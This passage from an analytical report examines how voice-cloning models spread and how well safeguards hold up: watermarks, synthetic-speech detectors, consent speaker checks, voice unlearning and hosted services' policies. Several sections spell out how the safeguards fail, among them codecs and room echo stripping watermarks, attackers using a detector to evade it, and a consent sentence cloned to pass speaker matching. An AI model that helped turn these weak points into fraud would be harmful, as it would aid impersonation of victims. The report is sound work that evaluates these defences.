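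It is less certain how these open models compare with the best closed services. Peng and colleagues asked 24 people to rate eight long conversations from each of six models. The larger VibeVoice averaged 3.76 out of 5, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro text-to-speech preview at 3.66 and ElevenLabs' v3 alpha at 3.40. The lead over Google was very small relative to the variation in individual ratings, and VibeVoice's own developers ran the test. The test dates from August 2025, and closed services have released newer models since. The results support the conclusion that an open model was competitive then, but not that open models lead now.

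None of these scores directly measures the danger. Software calculates a similarity score by comparing two recordings, but a poor copy may still fool a fraud victim who hears it over a phone line, perhaps in a panic. A bank's voice check might reject a copy that would convince a relative. *RVCBench* (2026) tests how robust voice cloning is, so it is more useful here than a general AI benchmark. But to know how much protection a lower score gives, researchers would need to play the copies under realistic conditions to people who know the speaker.

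### How far home computers trail the best language models

Data on how long the barrier lasts is much better for language models. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. It drew a trend line through the top scores of each group and measured the average gap in months between the lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
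|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2024. Six months later, Microsoft's Phi 4, with only 15 billion weights, scored 57.5%. Users still preferred Claude, which was 82 points ahead on LM Arena. This fits Epoch's warning that developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer than the lag in exam scores.

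The estimate also assumes fairly short texts. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, and Epoch calculates that the working record then grows to about 15 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the largest model an RTX 5090 could hold would have about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion.

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models of any size, including those that need a rented server, lag behind the best models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. In an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025, the gap averaged three months.

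Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones. Companies with closed models also hold back some of their best work, so their released models understate what they have.

Open models' lag behind closed ones varies with the skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, the best open model in October 2026 trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

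These figures measure reasoning, knowledge and coding, and they don't directly carry over to voice cloning. A model can be good at those tasks without being able to imitate a voice, and the reverse is also true, since Pocket TTS can imitate people but can't answer questions. The record of speech models is a better guide to cloning, and it shows that the cost barrier has already gone.

### How quickly running costs fall

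The lag shows when a comparable model becomes available, but somebody still has to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the price of achieving a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and October 2025. It calculates the price of running each language model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price per token that any hosting company charged.

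Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. For open models alone, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, it fell by a factor of about three a year, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. The rate depended heavily on the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

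With a steady rate of decline, it is easy to work out how long a price barrier lasts:

years = log(price now ÷ price the user can afford) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a system costs $100 an hour to run and a small group of fraudsters can afford $1 an hour. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the barrier lasts two years. If it falls fivefold, the barrier lasts nearly three years, and if it falls 1.7-fold, almost nine. Any forecast therefore depends mostly on the rate of decline, which nobody has measured for speech models in the same way.

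A lower price also doesn't always make a model easier to run at home. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and models that use only some of their experts for each token as two technical reasons why prices for the better models have fallen so fast. Of these, only distillation reduces the memory a model needs. A hosting company can spread the cost of memory over thousands of customers, while a home user has to buy all of it. So the fall in hosted prices probably exaggerates how quickly large models are becoming practical to run on home computers, though it is a good guide for someone willing to rent.

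Meanwhile, the cost of running a whole benchmark on the newest models has stayed flat or risen, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. A developer at the frontier can therefore have a cost barrier for as long as it keeps improving its models, but the barrier covers each ability for only a limited time.

### How much time a developer has to prepare

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model of this process. They start with the money a developer spends on computing for training. Hardware turns the money into calculations, and algorithms turn the calculations into performance:

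performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training a system to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance. The richest developers benefit too, so they can stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier performance.

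Other developers catch up with the leaders if performance reaches a ceiling, where further improvement has little practical value. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

Voice copying seems to have a ceiling of this kind, because once a listener can't tell a copy from the real person, a better copy is no more useful to a fraudster. ZipVoice scores close to a model more than ten times its size, which is consistent with such a ceiling, although neither score is perfect. Reasoning has no obvious ceiling yet, so the leaders can keep their advantage there.

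Pilz and colleagues' model deals with the cost of training, whereas the cost barrier is the cost of running a finished model. The two costs often fall together, since a smaller model is usually cheaper both to train and to run. But as Pilz and colleagues recognise, when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people avoid the cost of training and pay only to run it.

They argue that society's defences depend on the time between when a large developer discovers a dangerous ability and when that ability reaches people who would misuse it. The developer can start preparing before the public does, because it sees the model first. If it tests a new model for three months before launch, and the lags that Epoch measured hold, it has about seven months before an open model catches up and nine to fifteen months before something comparable runs on a gaming card. The seven-month period applies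 to criminals who can rent a server.

During this time, the developer could warn banks and phone companies, share test results with governments or help to build detectors. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders can use their better models for defence, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. They also warn that some abilities favour the attacker, and that a leader near a performance ceiling may have little technical advantage left. Both warnings seem to apply to synthetic voices. A fraudster only has to convince one person, and a detector has to recognise the fake from audio that has lost detail over the phone line.

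Even a lead of several months is useful only if defenders act quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Developers have no lead left in basic voice cloning, which anyone with an ordinary laptop has been able to do since January 2026 at the latest. A developer with a new, expensive cloning model therefore gains time only for the things it does better than small models.

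### What cost still protects in a conversational system

If cloning a voice is cheap and good reasoning is expensive, cost should protect a large conversational system's reasoning much more than its voice. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is a good test. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". It can use several software tools at once, recover when the user interrupts or changes a request, and say "let me check that" while it works. It is available only through OpenAI's servers, where classifiers monitor conversations and can halt those that break the rules on harmful content.

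OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so its running cost has to be inferred, and prices are only weak evidence. GPT-Realtime-Translate, which OpenAI launched alongside it for live translation, costs about $2 an hour, more than 30 times as much as Kokoro did in 2025. But that price includes profit, and GPT-Realtime-Translate has to understand speech as well as produce it.

A better approach is to ask what it takes to match GPT-5, the language model OpenAI uses for comparison. On the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. So when GPT-Realtime-2 came out, people could already download a model that reasons about as well as GPT-5, though they might have had to rent a server to run it.

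Models that can run on home computers were not far behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which fits on an RTX 5090 if each weight is stored in half a byte. It scores 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models of August 2025. The score is uncertain by several points either way, but the gap is close to Epoch's earlier estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lag.

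Cost protects a speech model's reasoning more than its ability to copy voices. Pocket TTS copies a voice with 100 million weights on an ordinary processor, while reasoning slightly below GPT-5's level takes about 350 times as many weights and a $2,500 graphics card. But cost protects only the newest reasoning, and the GPT-5 standard that OpenAI advertised in May 2026 was already nine months old.

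A hobbyist could also build a conversational system from separate parts. The 35-billion-weight model would take up about 19 gigabytes of the card's memory, or roughly 28 with its working record and other software. That leaves a little room for a speech recogniser, and Pocket TTS can run on the computer's main processor. The system would probably be slower and clumsier than GPT-Realtime-2, since each part has to wait for the one before it, and a model that reasons at length would leave awkward silences. It would have no classifier to end a fraudulent call.

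Many frauds don't need the reasoning. A fake voicemail from a grandson takes only a short script and a cloned voice. On a live call, a fraudster can type replies for Pocket TTS to speak, and the speech starts about a fifth of a second after it receives the text. Good automated conversation matters more to someone who wants to make thousands of calls at once without hiring staff. For now, the cost of a large conversational system limits the number and quality of such automated calls more than it stops anyone from faking a particular person's voice.

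## Experiments on the safeguards that can be attached to a speech model

Cost does little to stop someone from faking a particular person's voice, so protection has to come from listeners noticing the fake, software detecting it, or the developer restricting what the model will do. Researchers have tested all three, and some work well in the laboratory, but fewer keep working when the user has the model's weights and code.

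### What listeners can hear

Safeguards on a speech model have to make up for people's limited ability to recognise AI-generated voices by ear. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports listening tests in which participants took an AI-generated voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, little better than chance. The participants knew they were judging whether voices were real, whereas someone who answers a fraudulent call usually has no such warning.

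*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently tend to call voice clones human, even when the clones come from cheap tools that need little audio. It did not find that AI voices in general seem more human than real ones, an effect researchers have reported for AI-generated faces.

In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech, but the listeners got no better at telling it from real speech. Longer training might work. For now, advice to hang up and call back on a known number is probably more useful than advice to listen carefully, because calling back works no matter how good the clone is or who made it.

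### Watermarks

Researchers who design an inaudible watermark for speech often compare it with AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that makes the mark and a detector that looks for it. They learn together:

1. The generator takes a second of speech and produces a faint signal of the same length, which the software adds to the speech.
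2. The software removes the mark from random stretches, so that the detector has to learn where the mark is as well as whether there is one.
3. The software alters the audio in ways that often happen in ordinary use, such as adding noise or compressing it.
4. The detector estimates the probability that the mark is present at each of the 16,000 points that make up the second of sound.
5. Training adjusts both networks. Detection errors count against both of them, and audible changes to the speech count against the generator.

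The generator is also trained to hide the mark under the speech. People tend to miss a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range, so training penalises the mark most where it is loud compared with the speech around it.

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips, both unaltered and after 14 kinds of edit. On average, the detector found 98% of the marks and raised a false alarm on 4% of unmarked clips. One harsh filter caused nearly all the false alarms. These averages somewhat overstate how well the detector would work on a real platform, because the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each edit, and a platform wouldn't know which edit a clip had been through.

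False alarms matter a great deal on large platforms. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day. It would have to review a million genuine recordings daily if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, and 40 million if it were 4%.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message to show which model version or customer produced a clip. Identifying the source is less reliable than detecting the mark. When the message had to identify one of 10,000 possible sources, the software detected and correctly attributed only 56% of edited clips, and it attributed 12% of those it detected to the wrong source. A host would therefore also need its logs to accuse a customer of fraud. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use such marks to track dissidents, and companies could use them to identify whistleblowers.

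AudioSeal has done worse in more recent tests. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested it against 14 distortions. The hidden message survived several simple ones without error, but harsher ones raised the average share of wrong bits to almost 19%.

Audio watermarks are weakest against neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress speech and then rebuild it. The rebuilt speech sounds much the same but may lose the watermark, a faint signal that people can't hear. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) tested five earlier watermarks on 2,620 clips, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on clean audio. It used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed marks and false alarms. None of the five scored above 0.252 after any of three neural codecs. The paper's own watermark, trained with one of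 these codecs, scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on all three. Its sound quality was slightly below AudioSeal's on an automatic measure, and marking a clip took 171 milliseconds, which could be a problem in live conversation.

Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, also trained a watermark to survive neural codecs and compared it with AudioSeal on 1,000 clips. The table shows how many watermarks the software detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

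| What happened to the clip | AudioSeal | Juvela's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 96.8% |
| Heavy MP3 compression | 100% | 87.2% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 88.5% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| Six neural codecs, from worst to best | 0.9% to 100% | 62.6% to 98.0% |

Four of the six codecs reduced AudioSeal's detection rate to about 1% or 2%, close to random guessing. Juvela's mark did far better on those four but worse on almost everything else. It did poorly with room echo, which is a serious drawback because a fraudster may play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to a phone. A developer may therefore have to choose which kinds of damage its mark will survive.

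The mark can be lost even when nobody is trying to remove it. Chernin and Fetaya point out that phone calls, video meetings and online platforms routinely process speech with codecs and noise removers. So a missing mark is very weak evidence that a recording is real, even if the developer marks everything its model produces.

Developers also have to decide who gets the detector. San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker who had it could raise its error rate by around 80% with little loss of sound quality, while attackers without it had to damage the audio much more. They conclude that a developer can publish its training code but should keep the detector's weights private. Since anyone can download AudioSeal's detector, a developer that wants this protection has to train a new watermark generator and detector. It then has to host the detector itself, because it can't give copies to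 outside users such as banks or newspapers.

People who hold a speech model's weights and code can weaken the watermark or leave it out, even where the law requires one. Some developers try to make this harder by building the watermark into the way the model generates speech, instead of adding it afterwards. Chernin and Fetaya cite other researchers who suspect that such watermarks would be just as fragile. When a model is distributed openly, a watermark mainly identifies audio from people who don't mind having it identified. That still helps a platform label harmless synthetic speech, but it does little against fraud.

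### Detectors of synthetic speech

Software can also look for traces that speech generation leaves by accident. Engineers train a neural network on real and synthetic recordings to estimate how likely a new clip is to be synthetic. The developer of the speech model doesn't have to cooperate, so this is one of the few safeguards that can work against a voice clone made on somebody's laptop.

However, the network may learn the wrong traces. San Roman and colleagues tested a detector that perfectly separated real recordings from the output of Voicebox, a speech model made by Meta. They then passed the real recordings through a vocoder, the last stage of many speech generators. Accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on how much of each clip Voicebox had generated. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the vocoder more than the fake speech.

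Similar shortcuts may explain why detectors do badly outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages from social media and from suspicious recordings that people had sent to a free checking service. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Open-source audio detectors had scored close to 1 on the academic test sets their developers reported. On the new recordings, their AUC fell by 48% on average, and none scored above 0.58.

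Commercial detectors did better, though none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). People tended to send in clips that had already puzzled them, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than a bank or platform would normally see. But when Chandra and colleagues could not trace an audio clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which probably makes the commercial detectors look more accurate than they are.

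Detectors can improve if their training data resembles real use. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried to detect fraudulent calls to a bank. They asked 80 participants to act out honest and fraudulent calls with call-centre agents, using speech generators of their choice, and kept these calls out of the training data. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes that participants fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

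The detector's training data mattered more than its size. Adding speech sent over a phone line and other processed speech to the training data reduced missed fakes by 39% on laboratory sets and 57% on the acted calls. A detector with 3.6 million weights trained on this fuller data beat detectors about 90 times larger trained only on standard data.

Even so, the detector is not accurate enough for a bank to refuse service to every caller it flags, though it may be accurate enough to trigger an extra security question. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls a day and ten of the callers use a cloned voice. At the rates Delgado and colleagues measured, the detector would catch eight or nine of the clones and flag about 1,000 honest customers.

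Results like these also go out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the main benchmarks contain no fakes from the speech generators released in 2024 and 2025. *AUDDT* (2025) offers a tool that runs a detector on 31 datasets and reports each category separately, so that poor results in one category are visible even when the average is good. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that a detector's worst results matter more for security than its typical ones, because attackers look for the conditions it handles worst.

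Publishing a model's weights has mixed effects on detection. Defenders can generate as much training data for detectors as they want without asking the developer. But users can fine-tune the model, and a detector trained on the original may not recognise the altered version's speech. A developer that hosts its model and keeps records of what it generates can check a suspicious clip against them instead of guessing from the sound.

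### Matching the speaker to the consent recording

Speaker matching happens before the model produces any speech. The service compares the consent recording with the voice sample, using the same kind of similarity score that researchers use to judge a clone. If *a* and *b* are the lists of numbers that describe the two voices, then:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Identical lists score 1, and lists from unrelated voices score near 0. The service accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest users, whose recordings vary with a cold, a poor microphone or a noisy room.

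*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that a commercial Turkish speech system runs before making its more accurate kind of voice clone. The speaker has to read a random sentence aloud within 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks the words, and speaker matching checks the voice. In a test with 13 people, a speaker-matching threshold of 0.45 rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different speakers.

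The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests, assuming 200 come from impostors and 9,800 from honest users. The rates for the stricter and looser thresholds are invented for comparison.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Honest users refused | Impostors who pass, out of 200 | Honest users refused, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in *Alania-2* | 0.45% | 0.5% | About 1 | 49 |
| Stricter | 0.1% | 5% | Fewer than 1 | 490 |
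| Looser | 5% | 0.1% | 10 | About 10 |

On these numbers, the check looks excellent. It stops all but one of the impostors, and the 49 honest users it turns away can try again. The stricter threshold would stop the last impostor but turn away ten times as many honest users, which hardly seems worthwhile unless the clone could do exceptional damage.

But the measured rates are less certain than they look, because Saygili and colleagues had only 84 pairs of recordings from the same speaker. A single wrong rejection would be 1.2%, so the figure of 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. Even if the software had wrongly rejected none of the 84 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% or 4%, which would mean up to about 390 refusals in the example.

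The impostors in the test were also very easy to catch, because they were other people speaking in their own voices. Speaker matching shows that two recordings sound alike, but not that a live person made them. Clones from the same system had an average similarity of about 0.65 to 0.78 to real recordings of the speaker, well above the threshold if the check uses the same scale. The service therefore refuses to generate any sentence that it is currently asking someone to read. Saygili and colleagues don't report how often the check accepts synthetic speech, the error rate that matters most for deliberate fraud. If the check accepted half of all synthetic speech, and all 200 impostors used synthetic speech, 100 would pass instead of one. A service would also need a synthetic-speech detector, with all the limits described above.

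The check also doesn't cover instant clones, which need only a short recording. For these, users only have to state that they have the speaker's consent. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to extend the live check.

Speaker matching offers no protection once the weights are public. It is a separate program that controls whether a request reaches the model, and people who run the model themselves have no reason to install it. Hosted services use several kinds of consent step, and speaker matching can at least stop their casual users from cloning an acquaintance's voice.

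### Removing a named person's voice

A developer can also try to make the model itself unable to imitate a particular person's voice, which researchers call speaker unlearning. If it worked, the protection would be part of the weights and would be copied with them.

A cloning model can imitate people it has never heard, so leaving someone's recordings out of the training data isn't enough to prevent it from imitating them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. When they retrained their own copy of Voicebox from scratch without ten speakers, the similarity between its output and those speakers' voices only fell from 0.708 to 0.687.

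Their solution uses the original model as a teacher. If the original gets a text but no voice sample, it reads the text in a random voice. Kim and colleagues trained a new copy to produce this random-voice speech whenever it received a sample of one of the ten speakers. They also kept training it to imitate everyone else:

total error = 0.2 × error on other speakers + 0.8 × error on forgotten speakers

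Similarity to the forgotten speakers fell to 0.169, about the level of two different people. For other speakers, it barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.631. Human listeners rated the likeness to forgotten speakers 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44, while their ratings for other speakers stayed high.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) later applied the same method to a different model, F5-TTS, with less encouraging results. Similarity to the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, the copies of other voices got worse, and training took 430 hours on two graphics cards. Lee and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to make it perform well, but they used the code that Kim and colleagues released.

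Their own method needs no retraining. While the model is generating speech, the software compares its internal activity with the average for 30 other speakers. The difference gives a direction that represents what is distinctive about the protected person, and the software subtracts slightly more than all of the activity along it:

new activity = old activity − 1.2 × (the part that lies along the person's direction)

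This reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477, and it worked about as well for people who were not in the training data. It needs only one recording of the person, so a service could add someone to the list on the day they ask. Kim and colleagues achieved a much lower score of 0.169, although scores from different models and recordings aren't strictly comparable. At 0.477, some listeners might still recognise the person.

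Protecting more people is also harder. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 1, 15 and 100 speakers from the speech model StyleTTS2. They measured how well similarity scores separated forgotten speakers from the rest, where 1 is complete separation and 0.5 is none. Their strongest method scored 0.95 for one speaker, 0.76 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. With one speaker, it also nearly tripled the rate of misrecognised words in speech generated from that person's sample.

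With 15 or 100 speakers to forget, the model often replaced one forgotten voice with something close to another. This is to be expected, because a longer list leaves fewer unprotected voices similar to each forgotten one. Forgetting a few heads of state may be feasible, but these results give no reason to expect that a model could forget everyone who objects to being cloned. Kim and colleagues also warn that protecting one person may unfairly prevent someone with a similar voice from using the system. That could be a patient who wants to keep their own voice.

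These methods differ in what happens when the weights become public. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that filters and corrections applied while the model runs depend on the developer controlling the server. Changes to the weights, such as unlearning a voice, remain in the published file. Of the other safeguards discussed here, only a watermark built into the model shares this advantage. But further training can remove other kinds of safeguard, and it might also restore an unlearned voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave attempts at recovery to future work. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

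### Determined misuse and total harm

In all these experiments, researchers choose a set of edits, speakers or phone calls in advance and count the errors, whereas a real fraudster can keep trying and concentrate on whatever works. The participants in the Microsoft calls improvised, which is more realistic, but they had no money at stake and didn't have months to learn from failure. These error rates are therefore better evidence about careless users and first attempts than about professional fraud groups.

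It is also hard to predict how well safeguards work together. Suppose a consent check stops 95% of impostors and a detector catches 80% of clones. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attempts succeed. But someone who can beat the consent check is probably better than average at beating the detector too, so the true figure would be higher. None of these experiments measured the combined failure rate against people trying to defeat both.

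The effect on total harm is harder still to measure, because a fraudster whose request is blocked can switch to another tool. If a hosted service turns away 90 of 100 fraudsters and 80 of those 90 switch to a free model on a laptop, the service has stopped at most ten, though its own records would show a 90% success rate. To measure the real effect, researchers would need to compare fraud before and after a safeguard was introduced, and know which tool made each fake voice. Victims can rarely identify the tool, and a watermark would help only if the fraudster had used a service that adds one.

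## What hosted voice services have done in practice

Companies that host voice models can restrict who clones a voice, but some are much stricter than others. OpenAI withheld voice cloning from the general public for years, while several competitors offered it to anyone who ticked a box.

### How OpenAI limited Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and first tested it internally. In the summer of 2023 it showed policymakers what the model could do, then widened access in steps.

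| When | Who could use the model | Which voices they could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users, in the app's voice mode | Preset voices from professional actors |
| November 2023 | Developers, through an API | Six preset voices |
| From late 2023 | A few trusted partners | Voices of people who had given consent |

OpenAI made the partner tests public in March 2024.

Voice Engine can imitate any speaker from a 15-second sample, and each of the six preset voices comes from a 15-second recording of an actor. OpenAI enforced the limit of six only through its servers, which accepted any text from developers but no recordings. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have supplied a recording of anyone.

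High running cost probably did little to protect OpenAI's Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) calls it "a small model", and SiliconANGLE (2024) inferred from this that it needs limited computing infrastructure. OpenAI controlled the contexts in which the model was used by withholding the weights, much as it had with GPT-2.

Limiting users to preset voices protects particular people from impersonation, but it doesn't stop other kinds of fraud. A scammer can still use a preset voice to read out a fake message from the tax office.

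The trusted partners had more freedom, but they had to obtain explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They also could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. Among the partners, Age of Learning made voice-overs for children's lessons, and HeyGen translated videos while keeping the original speaker's voice.

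Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in the United States used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video recorded for a school project. An automatic consent check would struggle with a case like this, because the patient might be unable to read out a consent statement and a fraudster could also upload an old video. Her doctors knew who she was and could vouch for her. Vetting a small number of partners therefore allowed a use that would be risky to offer to everyone.

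OpenAI wrote in 2024 that any broad release of such technology should have two further protections: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. A few months later it said that GPT-4o, its new conversational model, would also launch with preset voices only.

### OpenAI's rules in 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to Custom Voices, a service that lets businesses use a voice of their own. It remained open only to "eligible customers", who had to apply through their account director or the sales team (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*).

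The 2026 developer guide from OpenAI sets out how a customer creates a voice from a recording:

1. The customer asks the sales team for access.
2. The speaker records a fixed sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. It states that the speaker owns the voice and consents to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it.
3. The customer uploads this consent recording and a separate voice sample of up to 60 seconds. OpenAI rejects them if the speaker departs from the script or if the two voices don't match.
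4. The customer can then use the voice in its products. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way, and requests for a deleted or revoked voice fail.

The fixed sentence blocks the simplest trick, submitting an old recording of the victim, because hardly any such recording would contain it. But a fraudster could generate the sentence in the victim's voice at home with a cloning program such as Pocket TTS, and the result might well pass the speaker match. OpenAI's guide describes no test for synthetic speech, though a company may prefer not to advertise one.

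Someone who can do this already has a clone and needs OpenAI less. OpenAI could still add a capable conversational model to go with the voice, which would be useful for making thousands of automated calls. The requirement to apply for access therefore probably gives more protection than the sentence does. It lets OpenAI ask who the customer is before they upload anything.

The consent wording is also rather broad. It names OpenAI but not the customer or the purpose, and a customer can use one consent recording to create several voices. An actor who reads the consent sentence for an audiobook has to rely on a contract and OpenAI's general usage rules to keep the voice out of advertisements. Revoking the voice prevents new speech but doesn't affect recordings the customer has already made.

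Many businesses don't need any particular person's voice, and OpenAI has a sensible way to serve them without offering cloning to everyone. Any API customer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent, and save up to 100 of the resulting voices. This requires no consent recording. OpenAI's rules forbid descriptions that ask for a named person, and a few sentences of text convey much less about someone's voice than a recording would.

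In 2024, OpenAI called for two protections: a speaker check and a no-go list. The guide describes the speaker check in detail but does not mention a no-go list.

### What other hosts require

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, asks for much less. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide last updated in October 2026, a customer can upload up to two minutes of audio and start using the voice immediately. The guide mentions neither a consent recording nor speaker matching, although xAI's website could include a step that the guide leaves out.

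xAI does impose some limits. It offers the feature only in the United States and excludes Illinois, perhaps because that state has a strict law on biometric data. Each team can have 30 voices unless it arranges for more. Only enterprise customers can create voices through the API, so everyone else has to do it by hand on the website. That would slow down someone who wanted to clone hundreds of people, but it would hardly inconvenience someone who wanted to clone one.

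The April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* has the strictest written rules. A business that wants to offer Microsoft's "personal voice" feature to the public must get advance approval for the purpose and for the categories of speech it will produce. Its users may clone only their own voices. They must record themselves in the business's own application, reading scripts that change each time, and can't upload an old recording. They must also record a statement of consent, and Microsoft can compare the voice in it with the voice in the other recordings.

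Microsoft bans any imitation of politicians or government officials, even with their consent. This is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on whether a politician really agreed, but it would also prevent a senator losing their speech to illness from using the service to keep their voice.

Much of the enforcement falls to Microsoft's customers. These businesses must build their applications to refuse old recordings, generate new scripts and limit what people can produce. Microsoft can cut off a business that neglects this, but only if it finds out.

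Saygili and colleagues are unusually frank about the gaps in Alania-2, the Turkish system that their company, PatientDesk AI, hosts. The company requires the live reading described earlier, of a sentence drawn from about three million, only for its more accurate clones. For instant clones, it only records the user's statement that the speaker has agreed, which may help an investigation but doesn't stop the user from lying. In the company's own measurements, instant clones scored about 0.66 for similarity to the speaker and the more accurate clones about 0.77, and a fraudster might accept the lower score to avoid the live reading.

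Alania-2 also has no watermark, and PatientDesk AI has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. The system labels each response as AI-generated, but only in the technical data that accompanies the audio, so a person who hears the voice over the phone never receives the label.

| Service | Who can clone a voice | Evidence that the speaker agreed | Rule on public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
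| OpenAI | Customers that OpenAI approves | A fixed sentence, matched to the sample | No specific rule in its guide for voices made from recordings |
| xAI | Customers in the US outside Illinois | None mentioned in its guide | None mentioned in its guide |
| Microsoft | Businesses with an approved purpose, and their users | A recorded statement, matched to newly recorded scripts | No politicians or officials, even with consent |
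| Alania-2, more accurate clones | Customers | A random sentence read live, matched to the sample | Consent only |
| Alania-2, instant clones | Customers | The user's statement | Consent only |

Running cost doesn't explain these differences. Alania-2 has 488 million weights, which take up about 1 gigabyte at two bytes each, so it would easily fit on a laptop. PatientDesk AI keeps control of the model by not releasing the weights, and then chooses how much checking to do.

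### The robocall in President Biden's voice

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of homes in the state received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's encouraged people not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted to creating the calls. He and a magician had cloned the voice with ElevenLabs, a hosted service, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), US Senate testimony on behalf of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products.

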